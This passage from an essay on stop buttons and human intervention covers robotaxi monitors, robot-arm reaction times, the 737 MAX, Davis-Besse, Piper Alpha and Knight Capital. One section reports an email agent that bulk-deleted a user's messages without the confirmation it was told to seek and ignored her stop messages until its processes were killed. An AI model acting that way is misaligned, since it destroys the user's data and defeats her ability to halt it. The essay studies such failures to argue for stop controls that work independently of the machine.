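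Crash reports give little evidence of whether the monitors' controls were adequate. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's accounts of 17 crashes, all with a monitor aboard. In eight, someone else ran into the robotaxi, usually while it was standing still, and no stop button could have prevented that. In seven, the robotaxi hit something, such as a curb, a parked tow truck, a metal chain or a dog. None of the accounts mentions a monitor trying to stop the car. The monitor in the chain crash may have seen the chain and pressed the stop button too late, or may never have seen it. When a robotaxi backed into an electrical pole at 1 mph, the stop button would have halted it almost at once, so the monitor probably either did not see the pole or did not expect the car to hit it.

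In the other two crashes, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward, and the remote operator drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor in the driver's seat in both crashes, which conflicts with reports that monitors sat in the passenger seat in July. If Engadget is right, both monitors had a brake pedal within reach and still did not prevent the crashes.

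Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes up to September, 24 of them without a monitor. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by then, which works out to about one crash every 80,000 miles. Jacobs gives one every 55,000 miles for July to November 2025, when every car had a monitor. These figures provide no evidence that the monitors prevented many crashes. They don't show that the monitors were useless either, because both figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and Tesla's software may have improved in the meantime.

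Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes. Electrek (2026) reports that after one of these, in Houston, Tesla for the first time named a remote operator as the driver in its report to the federal government. These operators could steer, brake and accelerate, all controls that the passenger seat lacked. In four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue when they took over. Each time, the operator caused a low-speed crash by setting the stationary car moving again, perhaps with a poor view of its surroundings.

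### An email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, was using an AI agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how she ordered it to stop by instant message, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer, according to a message she sent it, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

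Yue saw the danger, understood it and acted at once, but her phone could only send the agent messages, even though it looked like a control. A message stops an agent only if the agent's software processes it and acts on it. Killing the process would have worked regardless, because the operating system ends a program whatever the program is doing, but Yue had to get to the computer to do that. If an agent deletes five emails a second, it deletes 150 during a thirty-second run to the computer.

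Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* adds that Yue came to trust the agent after it did well on a small practice inbox. She believes that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its work to save space. The instruction to ask first may have been lost. That would explain why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it continued after she sent new messages telling it to stop. The evidence is Yue's own account and her screenshots, so the cause remains a guess. Still, it seems clear that a remote stop control should not depend on the agent to carry it out.

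### How far a robot arm travels before someone stops it

A stop button takes time to press even when it is close at hand. Researchers measured this time in the 1980s because of the danger from industrial robots. A worker who programs a robot often stands within reach of its arm, holding a control box called a teach pendant, which has an emergency-stop button. If the arm moves unexpectedly, she has to press the button before the arm reaches her.

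In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth between a starting point and a target. In each run of 20 to 30 movements, the arm overshot the target three times, and the men had to hit a large emergency button as soon as they noticed.

| Speed of the arm | Reaction time | Distance past the target |
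|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the arm's speed less than doubled the distance, because the men reacted sooner to the faster arm. Helander and colleagues think a fast overrun is easier to see. Slowing the arm therefore adds less safety than a designer would expect from the speeds alone.

The men had an easy job because they had practised, knew that the arm would overrun, and were watching for it, whereas a programmer is usually thinking about the program. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, ran a similar experiment with five students and four industrial workers. The arm travelled further before they responded when they had a more demanding task to do at the same time, when the light was very dim, and when the movement began at the edge of their field of view.

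A Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which Helander and colleagues summarize, came closer to a real surprise. Participants pressed a button to raise the robot's arm, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. To allow for slow responses, Sugimoto and colleagues added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s the arm travels 20 cm in that time, and they assumed that a worker's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot. The Japanese guidelines therefore recommended a speed of at most 14 cm/s for programming. The American standard allowed 25 cm/s, at which the arm would travel 35 cm and hit the worker. Helander and colleagues call the American limit arbitrary. Beauchamp recommended at most 17 cm/s, based on his own calculation, unless the robot has a *dead-man switch*, which the worker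 must hold down for the robot to move.

Accounts of the Japanese experiment differ on how participants responded. In Helander and colleagues' paper, they pushed a stop button. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a longer report from the same year, says participants released a button they were already holding. If the second account is right, the 0.53 seconds include no time for moving a hand to the button, and a worker who had to reach for a stop button would need longer.

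How long it takes to reach an emergency stop depends partly on where the button is. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only how long the reach took. Twelve men held a pendant while a robot repeated a task, and when the arm moved erratically, they lifted their fingers from a touch pad and pressed the emergency stop. Collins tried ten positions and two sizes of button. The fastest average was 0.110 seconds, for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant, and the slowest was 0.169 seconds, for a half-inch button on its left side. He recommends putting the button on the front with the other keys, so that the hand can move in one direction without turning a corner.

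That is sound advice, but the difference between the best and the worst button is only 0.06 seconds, in which an arm moving at 25 cm/s covers 1.5 cm. A button further away costs more. Helander and colleagues propose to estimate the movement with Fitts's law, a standard formula in which the time for a hand to reach a button of size *S* at distance *D* is

*T* = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

where *I* is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a button 2.5 cm across, this gives 0.15 to 0.26 seconds from 10 cm away and 0.32 to 0.55 seconds from 60 cm away. At 25 cm/s, the arm covers another 4 to 7 cm in the difference. If the worker has to take a step to reach the button, the formula no longer applies and the delay is longer still.

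People may also stand closer to a slow arm. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked people to stand as close to an approaching arm as they considered safe. When the arm moved at 46 cm/s, the median distance was 19.5 cm, which the arm covers in 0.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s, the median was 1.3 cm, which leaves 0.09 seconds, too little time for anyone to press a button. The participants were students in a laboratory, and a slow arm also does less damage when it hits someone. Still, a speed limit based on a distance of 20 cm does not protect a worker who stands 1 cm from the arm because it feels safe.

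### Knowing which button to press

Helander and Karwan also spent six days at a factory where robots welded steel frames for computer cabinets. The two operators stood 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle when they reprogrammed a weld. The factory used two models of robot for similar work, and their pendants differed greatly in layout and operation. The operators said this was confusing. An operator who has used one pendant all week may press the same place on the other pendant when the arm suddenly comes towards her.

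Nobody recorded such an accident at the factory. But Helander and Karwan cite a Swedish investigation of fifteen accidents with industrial robots, in which a common cause was "pushing the wrong controls". Their summary does not show how many of the workers were trying to stop a robot, so this is weaker evidence than the other cases here, but it is direct evidence that people who work beside robots get hurt by pressing the wrong button. Using the same layout on every pendant would be a cheap way to prevent some of these mistakes.

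### A control with too little effect

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A faulty sensor reading had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did this with an electric motor that tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

According to the preliminary report that Ethiopia's accident investigators published the following month, the crew switched off the motor less than a minute after MCAS first activated. This was the right control, and it stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer. But it also disabled the switches the pilots could have used to tilt the stabilizer back with the motor. They could then move the stabilizer only by hand, using a cockpit wheel connected to it by cables. The first officer tried the wheel and told the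 captain that it was not working.

The force of the air on the tail probably made the trim wheel very hard to turn. The engines were still at take-off power, the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum permitted speed, and both pilots were pulling back on their control columns to hold the nose up, all of which make the wheel harder to move. About half a minute before the end, the flight recorder registered two short electric commands to raise the nose, so the motor evidently had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

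The pilots could reach the wheel and knew what it was for. Reducing thrust earlier might have kept it usable, and American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Even so, such a wheel will work when someone tests it on the ground or at moderate speed. A control has to work well enough in the conditions the hazard creates, and these may get worse while the operator tries other remedies.

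### When stopping is the hazard

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo taxi onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped. According to Waymo's crash report, as described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, on a stretch without a shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it safely. A fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane while trying to do the same. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

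The Waymo stopped by itself, and it is unclear whether the company's remote staff could have moved it in time. An emergency-stop button would not have helped, because it would have left the car in the same place. After a car stops in a lane, the danger to everyone else keeps accumulating until someone moves the car. If each vehicle that passes has a 1% chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash is about 5% after five vehicles and 63% after a hundred. Understanding AI also reports a passenger's account of a Waymo that braked abruptly on a highway ramp in Miami in March 2026 and blocked the ramp for 45 minutes, until a truck towed the car away. Several cars had to swerve around it, but nobody crashed.

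These cases are rare. Understanding AI's reporters examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, during a period in which Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. They found that other drivers were mainly responsible for most of the crashes. When the Waymo may have been at fault, it had almost always been too cautious, typically stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

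Moving off again can be just as harmful as staying put. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but rolled onto his foot at 4 mph and stayed there for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off. His foot was not broken. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, as a driver might after a minor collision, dragging her about 20 feet.

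The right command was therefore to move the car a little in one case and to keep it still in the other. A remote operator could choose correctly only if she could see, or learn from someone at the scene, that a person was under the car. She would also need a command for rolling half a metre as well as one for stopping. The same problem arises with robot arms, because an emergency stop pressed after the arm has pinned a worker against a wall may hold the arm there.

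### Correcting the machine without switching it off

A stop button gives the operator only two choices: leave the machine alone or stop it. Many hazards call for a smaller correction than stopping. A driver passing a truck that strays towards her lane may only want to move half a metre to the left.

Driver-assistance systems differ in whether they keep helping to hold the lane while the driver steers within it. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a study for the insurer-funded American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calls a system *cooperative* if it does. At the time of the study, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' switched off their steering support as soon as the driver steered.

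Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars. They showed them videos, filmed from a car with the system running, of an empty road, a pickup with a trailer hugging the lane line, and the same pickup swerving in and out of its lane. After each one, the owners said what they would do. For the swerving pickup, the answers were:

| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative steering | No | No | Yes | Yes |
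| Designed for hands-free driving on some roads | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the swerving pickup. The figure was 40% for the pickup on the lane line, and there was practically no difference on the empty road. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Mueller calls these differences sizable. They are sizable in relative terms, but even among owners of systems without shared steering, only about one in ten would have had no hands on the wheel.

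A small correction might help because, as the worked example for the tractor suggests, a supervisor should act on weaker evidence when acting needlessly causes little trouble. If steering half a metre to the left switches the system off, the driver has to switch it on again, so she may wait until she is surer that the pickup is dangerous. The participants in Lee and colleagues' simulator, who were slow to act on hazards they had already seen, also had to switch the system back on whenever they braked or steered.

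But this explanation requires drivers to know how their car responds, and most of the owners did not. In all four groups, most owners believed that their system stayed on while they steered, and only a small minority thought it switched off completely. Mueller and colleagues suggest that shared steering influences drivers without their knowing it. This could happen if drivers learn a habit from how the wheel feels without being able to describe it. Alternatively, people who like to steer may buy different cars. The survey recorded what owners said they would do after watching a video, so it cannot show whether they would intervene sooner. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to the two kinds of steering, in otherwise identical cars, would be much more convincing.

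A Tesla owner who wrongly expects the car to hold the lane again after she steers around a pickup may relax her grip and find the car drifting. Defenders of support that switches off when the driver steers argue that it avoids the opposite confusion, in which the driver thinks the support is off and the car steers against her. Mueller and colleagues add that some systems that stay on resist the driver so strongly that people complain of having to fight them. The driver can then make a correction, but it has too little effect, much like the wheel on flight 302, though with far less at stake.

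Small corrections also cannot replace a full stop. A driver heading straight for a stationary car needs to brake or leave the lane, and Yue could not have saved her inbox by retrieving one email at a time. A machine probably needs both kinds of control, and the operator needs to be able to tell them apart by feel or position while using them.

### Stops that people press by mistake

One objection to putting a stop button within easy reach is that people will press it by accident or without good reason. The Cybercab, a newer car for Tesla's robotaxi service, has its Stop button on the ceiling between two touch-operated lights, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. A rider reaching for a light in the dark could easily press Stop instead.

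The harm from a mistaken press depends on what the button does. The Cybercab's button requests an immediate pull-over and connects the rider to support staff, so a mistaken press probably means a short delay at the roadside. A button that stopped the car in its lane would be much more dangerous to press by mistake, especially on a freeway. The objection is therefore strongest against stops that do not leave the car in a safe state, and making the stop safer answers it better than moving the button further away.

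A protective cover is another common answer, but lifting it takes time. If that takes half a second, a robot arm moving at 25 cm/s travels another 12.5 cm, more than the whole overrun at that speed in Helander and colleagues' experiment. The same delay hardly matters to a supervisor with a minute to respond, so a cover suits a control that is rarely needed urgently and could do serious harm if used by mistake, such as one that cuts a drone's engine in flight.

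Designers can also change which hand movements trigger a control. Collins's emergency buttons stood five eighths of an inch above the pendant's surface and had to travel three sixteenths of an inch, which makes a light brush less likely to set them off. With a dead-man switch, the main risk is that a startled worker may clench her hand instead of letting go. Many robot pendants therefore have a three-position switch, which lets the robot move only while the worker holds it in the middle position and stops it if she lets go or squeezes hard.

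Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent through design. A rider might press Stop because she has spotted a friend on the pavement, and a fleet whose cars often pulled over for such reasons would annoy other road users. Under Tesla's guide, the button is for emergencies only, and pressing it ends the ride. That should discourage frivolous use, but it also means that a rider who is merely uneasy about the car's driving has to decide whether her unease justifies ending the ride.

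## When stopping is costly or needs permission

Supervisors of larger machines can lose much more than a taxi ride by pressing Stop. Some have held back even though they understood the danger, had several minutes to act and had a working control.

Suppose the tractor's supervisor thinks it will probably miss its turn. She may hesitate because an emergency stop at full power would wreck the gearbox. She may expect the farm manager to blame her if the stop proves unnecessary. Or she may believe that only he can order a stop. These reasons call for different remedies. A gentler way of stopping would protect the gearbox, but it wouldn't help a supervisor who is waiting for the manager's permission.

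### Emergency cooling at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on Lake Erie in Ohio. At 1:35 in the morning on 9 June 1985, one of the two main pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and thirty seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and the plant normally removes this heat by boiling water in the steam generators. But the second main pump lost its steam supply, and then both emergency pumps cut out. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigation report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the steam generators received no water for nearly 12 minutes.

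The operators had another way to cool the reactor, called feed-and-bleed. They could open valves to let hot coolant out of the reactor system while pumping fresh water in. This would have released radioactive coolant inside the containment building and kept the plant shut for days of cleaning. The emergency procedure required feed-and-bleed once both steam generators had boiled dry and no water was reaching them.

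| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35:30 | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| about 1:40 | The last water from the main pumps stops flowing |
| 1:41:44 | The second emergency pump cuts out |
| 1:44 | Operators run to the pumps and valves |
| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators are dry by the procedure's definition |
| 1:51:30 | A small backup pump delivers water to one steam generator |
| 1:53:22 | The first emergency pump delivers water |

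The shift supervisor never ordered feed-and-bleed. By the time the water returned, the procedure had required it for more than two and a half minutes. One of his operators suggested it twice, and the operations superintendent told him by telephone to prepare for it if an emergency pump was not working within a minute. The supervisor later told the investigators that it was "a pretty drastic step" and that he had not wanted to take it prematurely. He expected his colleagues to have the pumps running soon. He also trusted feed-and-bleed because of his simulator training, and said he would have used it if necessary.

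The price was one obstacle. Another was that the supervisor meant to wait until the procedure required feed-and-bleed, but did not know that it already did. A steam generator counted as dry when its water level fell below 8 inches. He had to read that level from a gauge that ran from 0 to 250. A generator also counted as dry when its pressure was below a certain value and falling, but no instrument in the control room recorded whether the pressure was falling. A computer display could have shown both trends, but it was out of order.

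Waiting may also have been reasonable. The superintendent knew of calculations in which the reactor core would probably stay under water if cooling began within half an hour. In one set of calculations, which used cautious assumptions and assumed the operators did nothing, the core began to emerge from the water after about 37 minutes. The crew actually restored the water in about 12 minutes.

They were partly lucky, however. Acting at 30 minutes prevented damage only in the calculations where the small backup pump was working. Without that pump, sending water into the reactor system and opening the relief valve only delayed the uncovering of the core to a little over an hour. The crew had taken the pump out of service in January by closing four valves and removing its fuses. The assistant shift supervisor hurried between four places and had it ready in about 4 minutes, while colleagues who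 had walked through the same procedure needed 15 to 20. At their pace, the pump would have delivered water 23 to 28 minutes after the loss, close to the half-hour limit. The emergency pumps might have restarted even without the backup pump, but the supervisor could not count on that.

A few minutes earlier, the same crew had been quick to intervene. An operator saw that the emergency water system was about to start automatically, and asked permission to start it by hand to save time, as his training recommended. He pushed the wrong two buttons, which cut off both steam generators from the emergency pumps, and the supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later. The crew acted at once because starting the system early seemed to have no downside, whereas the supervisor delayed feed-and-bleed because it would have meant days of lost production. The worked example about the losses from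 a needless stop predicts the same difference.

Fear of causing damage also slowed people down on a smaller scale. One of the operators who ran to the emergency pumps had to open a valve against high-pressure steam, but he was so careful not to break anything that he did not turn the handwheel hard enough. A more experienced colleague arrived and opened the valve with a wrench.

The NRC team concluded that operators have "a natural reluctance" to take any action that could lead to a long shutdown, and that procedures should account for this by giving precise instructions. More than twenty years later, the NRC training manual *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event* (2008) still required trainees to explain why a supervisor might be reluctant to use feed-and-bleed.

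### Who pays for a needless stop

The shift supervisor was weighing costs to the plant, but an operator may also consider what she herself could lose. In the worked example, when a needless stop is cheap, the farm is better off stopping the tractor whenever the chance of trouble exceeds 1.6%.

Suppose the manager reprimands the tractor's supervisor for needless stops, and each reprimand is as bad for her as losing 100 units. In an accident, the farm would lose 1,000 units but she would lose only 200, because she could put much of the blame on the tractor. If a late stop still fails 60% of the time, her own threshold for stopping is 100 / (100 + 0.6 × 200), or about 45%. She would therefore let the tractor run with a 40% chance of trouble. Her reasoning would be correct given her own losses, and the manager may not realize that his reprimands led to it.

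He could try to correct this by punishing accidents too. If an accident cost her 2,000, her threshold would fall to about 8%. But she would then have a strong reason to hide near misses, and the farm needs to know about those to find a better place for the marker before the ditch.

There is little direct evidence that fear of blame delayed the emergency cooling at Davis-Besse. The shift supervisor said he hesitated because of the cost of the cleanup and because he hoped the pumps would work again. Operators did worry that they would lose their jobs if the NRC kept the plant closed. Investigations can also be unpleasant even for people who have just prevented an accident, and one operator said he felt more uncomfortable being interviewed than he had in the pump room during the emergency.

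### The platforms around Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, an explosion set it on fire. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*, the gas pipeline from Tartan ruptured at about 22:20 and at first released around three tonnes of gas per second. A second gas pipeline ruptured at about 22:50, and the one to Claymore at about 23:20. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that only 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Two members of a rescue crew also died.

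The neighbouring platforms did not shut down production when they learned of the fire. Claymore kept producing oil for most of an hour. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticized the delay in his 1990 report.

Accounts differ on why the platform managers delayed shutting down. Some hold that they needed approval from the company's management on shore. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, a short teaching text, attributes the delay to company pressure to maintain production. Managers who lack the authority to shut down need a new rule that grants it, but such a rule might change nothing for managers who already have the authority and expect the company to resent a shutdown, because they will probably telephone the shore anyway.

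Asking for permission also takes time, and the hazard may make asking impossible. The first explosion cut communications between Piper Alpha and the other platforms, so the managers of those platforms lacked information they wanted. Anyone who spent twenty minutes finding out what had happened and getting approval would have been too late to act before the first gas pipeline ruptured.

A prompt shutdown might not have saved Piper Alpha. The gas pipelines were long and under high pressure, so they would still have held a great deal of gas even if the other platforms had stopped pumping at once, and nobody could have emptied them in twenty minutes. Stopping the oil might have helped more, since oil feeding the fire heated the gas pipelines. The managers could not have known at 22:05 how much a shutdown would help, but they should have stopped anyway, because a chance of saving people on a burning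 platform was worth the certain loss of some production.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty computer program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. On the eighth, a technician had left an old program that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the servers turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

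Senior staff at Knight noticed as soon as the market opened that large positions were building up in one of the company's accounts. But the company had no procedure for such an emergency and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old program then started on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

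The technicians could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong with it. The account had a limit of $2 million, and the unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed the limit within the first second. But the screen staff used to monitor positions did not show the limits, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. As at Davis-Besse, the people in charge could not easily see that they had crossed a limit.

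The SEC did not establish whether anyone at Knight wanted to disconnect the system and hesitated. Disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate customer orders, and the disruption would have been considerable because the system handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares. Or everyone may have assumed the technicians would find the fault in another minute or two. Any of these explanations would fit the 45 minutes, so Knight is better evidence of what happens without a stop rule than of fear or missing permission.

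Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the regulator's first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### How often people hold back

Investigators studied Davis-Besse, Piper Alpha and Knight Capital because something went wrong or nearly did. To find out how often people hold back, we also need to count the times when holding back did no harm.

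Airlines have made such counts. Pilots call an approach *unstable* if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it descends through a set height, often 1,000 feet above the runway. Airline rules generally require the crew to make a *go-around*, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation, estimated in its 2017 report on go-around decisions that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. About 4% of all approaches are unstable, so about 400 in every 10,000 should end in a go-around for this reason, and about 12 do.

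The Foundation's project also surveyed pilots. Those who had continued an unstable approach remembered feeling less at risk than those who had gone around, and pilots often considered the criteria unrealistic. Airline managers did little about crews who broke the rule. Many of these pilots evidently did not believe they were in danger, so not all of the 97% who continue recognized a hazard and were afraid to act. Their memories may be unreliable, since an approach probably seems less risky after a safe landing.

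Hospital studies come closer to measuring people who are worried but do not act. Many hospitals have an emergency team that nurses and doctors can call when a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure or other signs pass certain limits. In the MERIT trial (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), 12 of 23 Australian hospitals were randomly chosen to introduce such a team. Staff called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for calling it and later went to intensive care.

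Shearer and colleagues asked staff at an Australian health service about this in a 2012 study. Among patients who met the criteria, 42% did not receive the required response. But 69% of the staff involved had recognized that their patient met the criteria, and 76% had been quite or very concerned. So for most of them, the failure came after they had noticed and understood the danger.

In 2006, Jones and colleagues published a survey of 351 nurses at a Melbourne hospital where nurses could call the medical emergency team themselves. Only 2% said they made fewer calls because they feared criticism of their care, and 10% said they did so because others might say the patient was not ill enough. But 72% said they would call the ward's doctor before the team, although the hospital's protocol did not require it. These answers may understate the role of fear, because nurses may have been unwilling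 to admit it and calling the doctor first is also a way to share the blame for a needless call. Still, the survey suggests that staff can keep seeking permission out of habit long after a hospital has stopped requiring it.

### If most continued approaches end safely

A pilot could object that these figures make people look worse than they are, since nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing and most patients with one abnormal reading do not die. It seems unfair to call a decision wrong because it ends badly on rare occasions. A go-around also has its own risks. In 2016, a flydubai airliner crashed during its second go-around at Rostov-on-Don in Russia, killing all 62 people on board.

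Suppose 4% of approaches are unstable and one continued unstable approach in 100,000 ends in a serious accident. The accident rate is invented, but the argument holds for any small figure. A pilot who makes 400 approaches a year for thirty years will have about 480 unstable ones. If she continues them all, she has about a 0.5% chance of an accident in her career. About 199 out of 200 such pilots will retire with hundreds of experiences that seem to confirm that continuing is safe. But if airlines together make 30 million landings a year and crews continue 97% of the unstable approaches, there will be about twelve accidents a year.

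The large total does not by itself prove the pilots wrong. If continuing is worth a risk of one in 100,000 on one occasion, it is also worth it on a million similar occasions. If an accident cost $500 million, the expected loss from each continued approach would be $5,000. A go-around uses fuel, delays the flight and adds a small risk, so depending on the exact figures, the rule might cost more than it saves.

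But an airline choosing a policy can consider things that a pilot deciding about one landing cannot. It can count accidents and near misses over millions of flights, rather than rely on one pilot's experience, to find out which kinds of instability are dangerous. Approaches that are slightly too fast at 1,000 feet may be almost as safe as normal ones, while those that are much too fast at 300 feet may account for most of the risk. The airline can also consider how a rule that crews follow affects what they do beforehand. A pilot who knows she will have to go around if her approach is unstable has a reason to slow down earlier, but she loses that reason if she can decide at the last moment whether continuing looks safe.

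So a pilot can reasonably think that a particular landing will end safely, and the airline can still be wrong to let her act on that judgment. The objection does hold against a rule with badly chosen criteria. If pilots can see that most of the approaches the rule forbids are harmless, they will make exceptions for the dangerous ones too. The Flight Safety Foundation therefore recommended that airlines enforce their criteria and also revise them so that pilots find them realistic.

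The same reasoning applies to Davis-Besse. The supervisor's wait ended well, but he may just have been lucky. Whether he should have waited depends on how often waiting would end well for supervisors with dry steam generators and a crew working on the pumps.

### Giving front-line staff the authority to stop

Operators who wait for permission to act can be given it in advance. The MERIT trial tested this fairly directly by allowing ward staff to summon the emergency team without asking a senior doctor. These staff made more emergency calls than staff in the comparison hospitals (8.7 per 1,000 admissions against 3.1), but cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care combined were not significantly less frequent (5.3 per 1,000 admissions against 5.9).

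One possible reason is that staff still did not call the teams for most of the patients who needed them. The teams may also have arrived too late to help, or been unable to do much for these patients. Later reviews have found fewer cardiac arrests in hospitals with such teams, but many of the included studies only compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team, when other things may also have improved. Having the authority to intervene seems to make people do so more often, but still far less often than the rules require.

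Giving operators more authority will help least when they already have permission to act. The shift supervisor at Davis-Besse was in charge, and his superior had just told him to prepare for feed-and-bleed. He held back because of what it would do to the plant. Reducing those consequences would have helped him more than additional authority, though there are few ways to do this at a nuclear plant.

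On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section. Pulling the cord needlessly therefore causes little disruption, and a worker can do it as soon as she is in doubt. A tractor's supervisor could have a similar button that slows the tractor to gain time and alerts the manager to ask for help.

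### Protection from blame

A manager who wants earlier stops should excuse needless ones. In the example above, removing the reprimand reduces the supervisor's loss from a needless stop from 100 to perhaps 10, for the trouble of driving out to the field. If her loss from an accident is still 200, her threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. But if the manager also promises never to blame her for an accident, and her loss from one falls to 20, her threshold rises again to 45%. A general promise not to blame anyone may therefore encourage reporting without making people stop sooner.

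The evidence that such promises work is weak. Many airlines have long promised not to penalise pilots for going around, yet crews still continue nearly all unstable approaches. Crews might go around even less often without the promise, but it cannot have removed the main obstacle. One reason may be that continuing usually carries no penalty either. A crew that goes around has to explain the delay to passengers, burn more fuel and fly a demanding manoeuvre, while a crew that lands from an unstable approach mostly hears nothing more about it. An airline can change this without punishing anyone, by having someone talk to the crew about each unstable approach that shows up in flight recorder data.

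Staff also have to believe the promise, and they will judge it by what happens to the first person who relies on it. If the farm manager says he welcomes early stops but sighs when he hears about one, the supervisor will probably take the sigh more seriously than the statement.

### Stopping without anyone's decision

An automatic stop doesn't require an operator to overcome fear or get permission. The one at Davis-Besse worked well that night. When the first pump failed, the operators opened a spray valve to hold down the pressure and keep the reactor running. The pressure still reached the set limit, and the reactor shut down automatically half a minute after the pump had stopped. No one had to weigh the lost production against the danger. The procedure also had a fixed criterion for starting the emergency cooling, but a person had to order it, and it never started.

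Knight, too, had an automatic stop in another part of the company, where one trading group's computers halted some strategies when losses passed a limit. If a similar control had covered the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, the staff could have looked for the fault while the system was disconnected.

A 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues gives some evidence that it helps to have someone other than the bedside staff take the first step. At Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, a computer used patients' records to estimate who was likely to deteriorate, and nurses at a remote centre then contacted the hospital's own emergency nurses about those patients. Among patients whose records reached the alert level, deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower than among similar patients before the system was in use. The hospitals introduced the system one after another, in an order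 that wasn't random, so other improvements may have contributed.

Automatic stops can also cause the emergency they are meant to prevent. At Davis-Besse, a safety system closed two large valves when nothing was wrong with the steam lines, which cut off steam to the second main pump. Reopening the valves normally takes at least half an hour. A designer can accept occasional false stops if the machine remains in a safe state afterwards, as a reactor usually does when it shuts down and a trading system does when it disconnects. False starts of feed-and-bleed would be much harder to accept. If it had started automatically one minute after both steam generators were dry, it would have begun 99 seconds before water returned, and the plant would have faced days of unnecessary cleaning.

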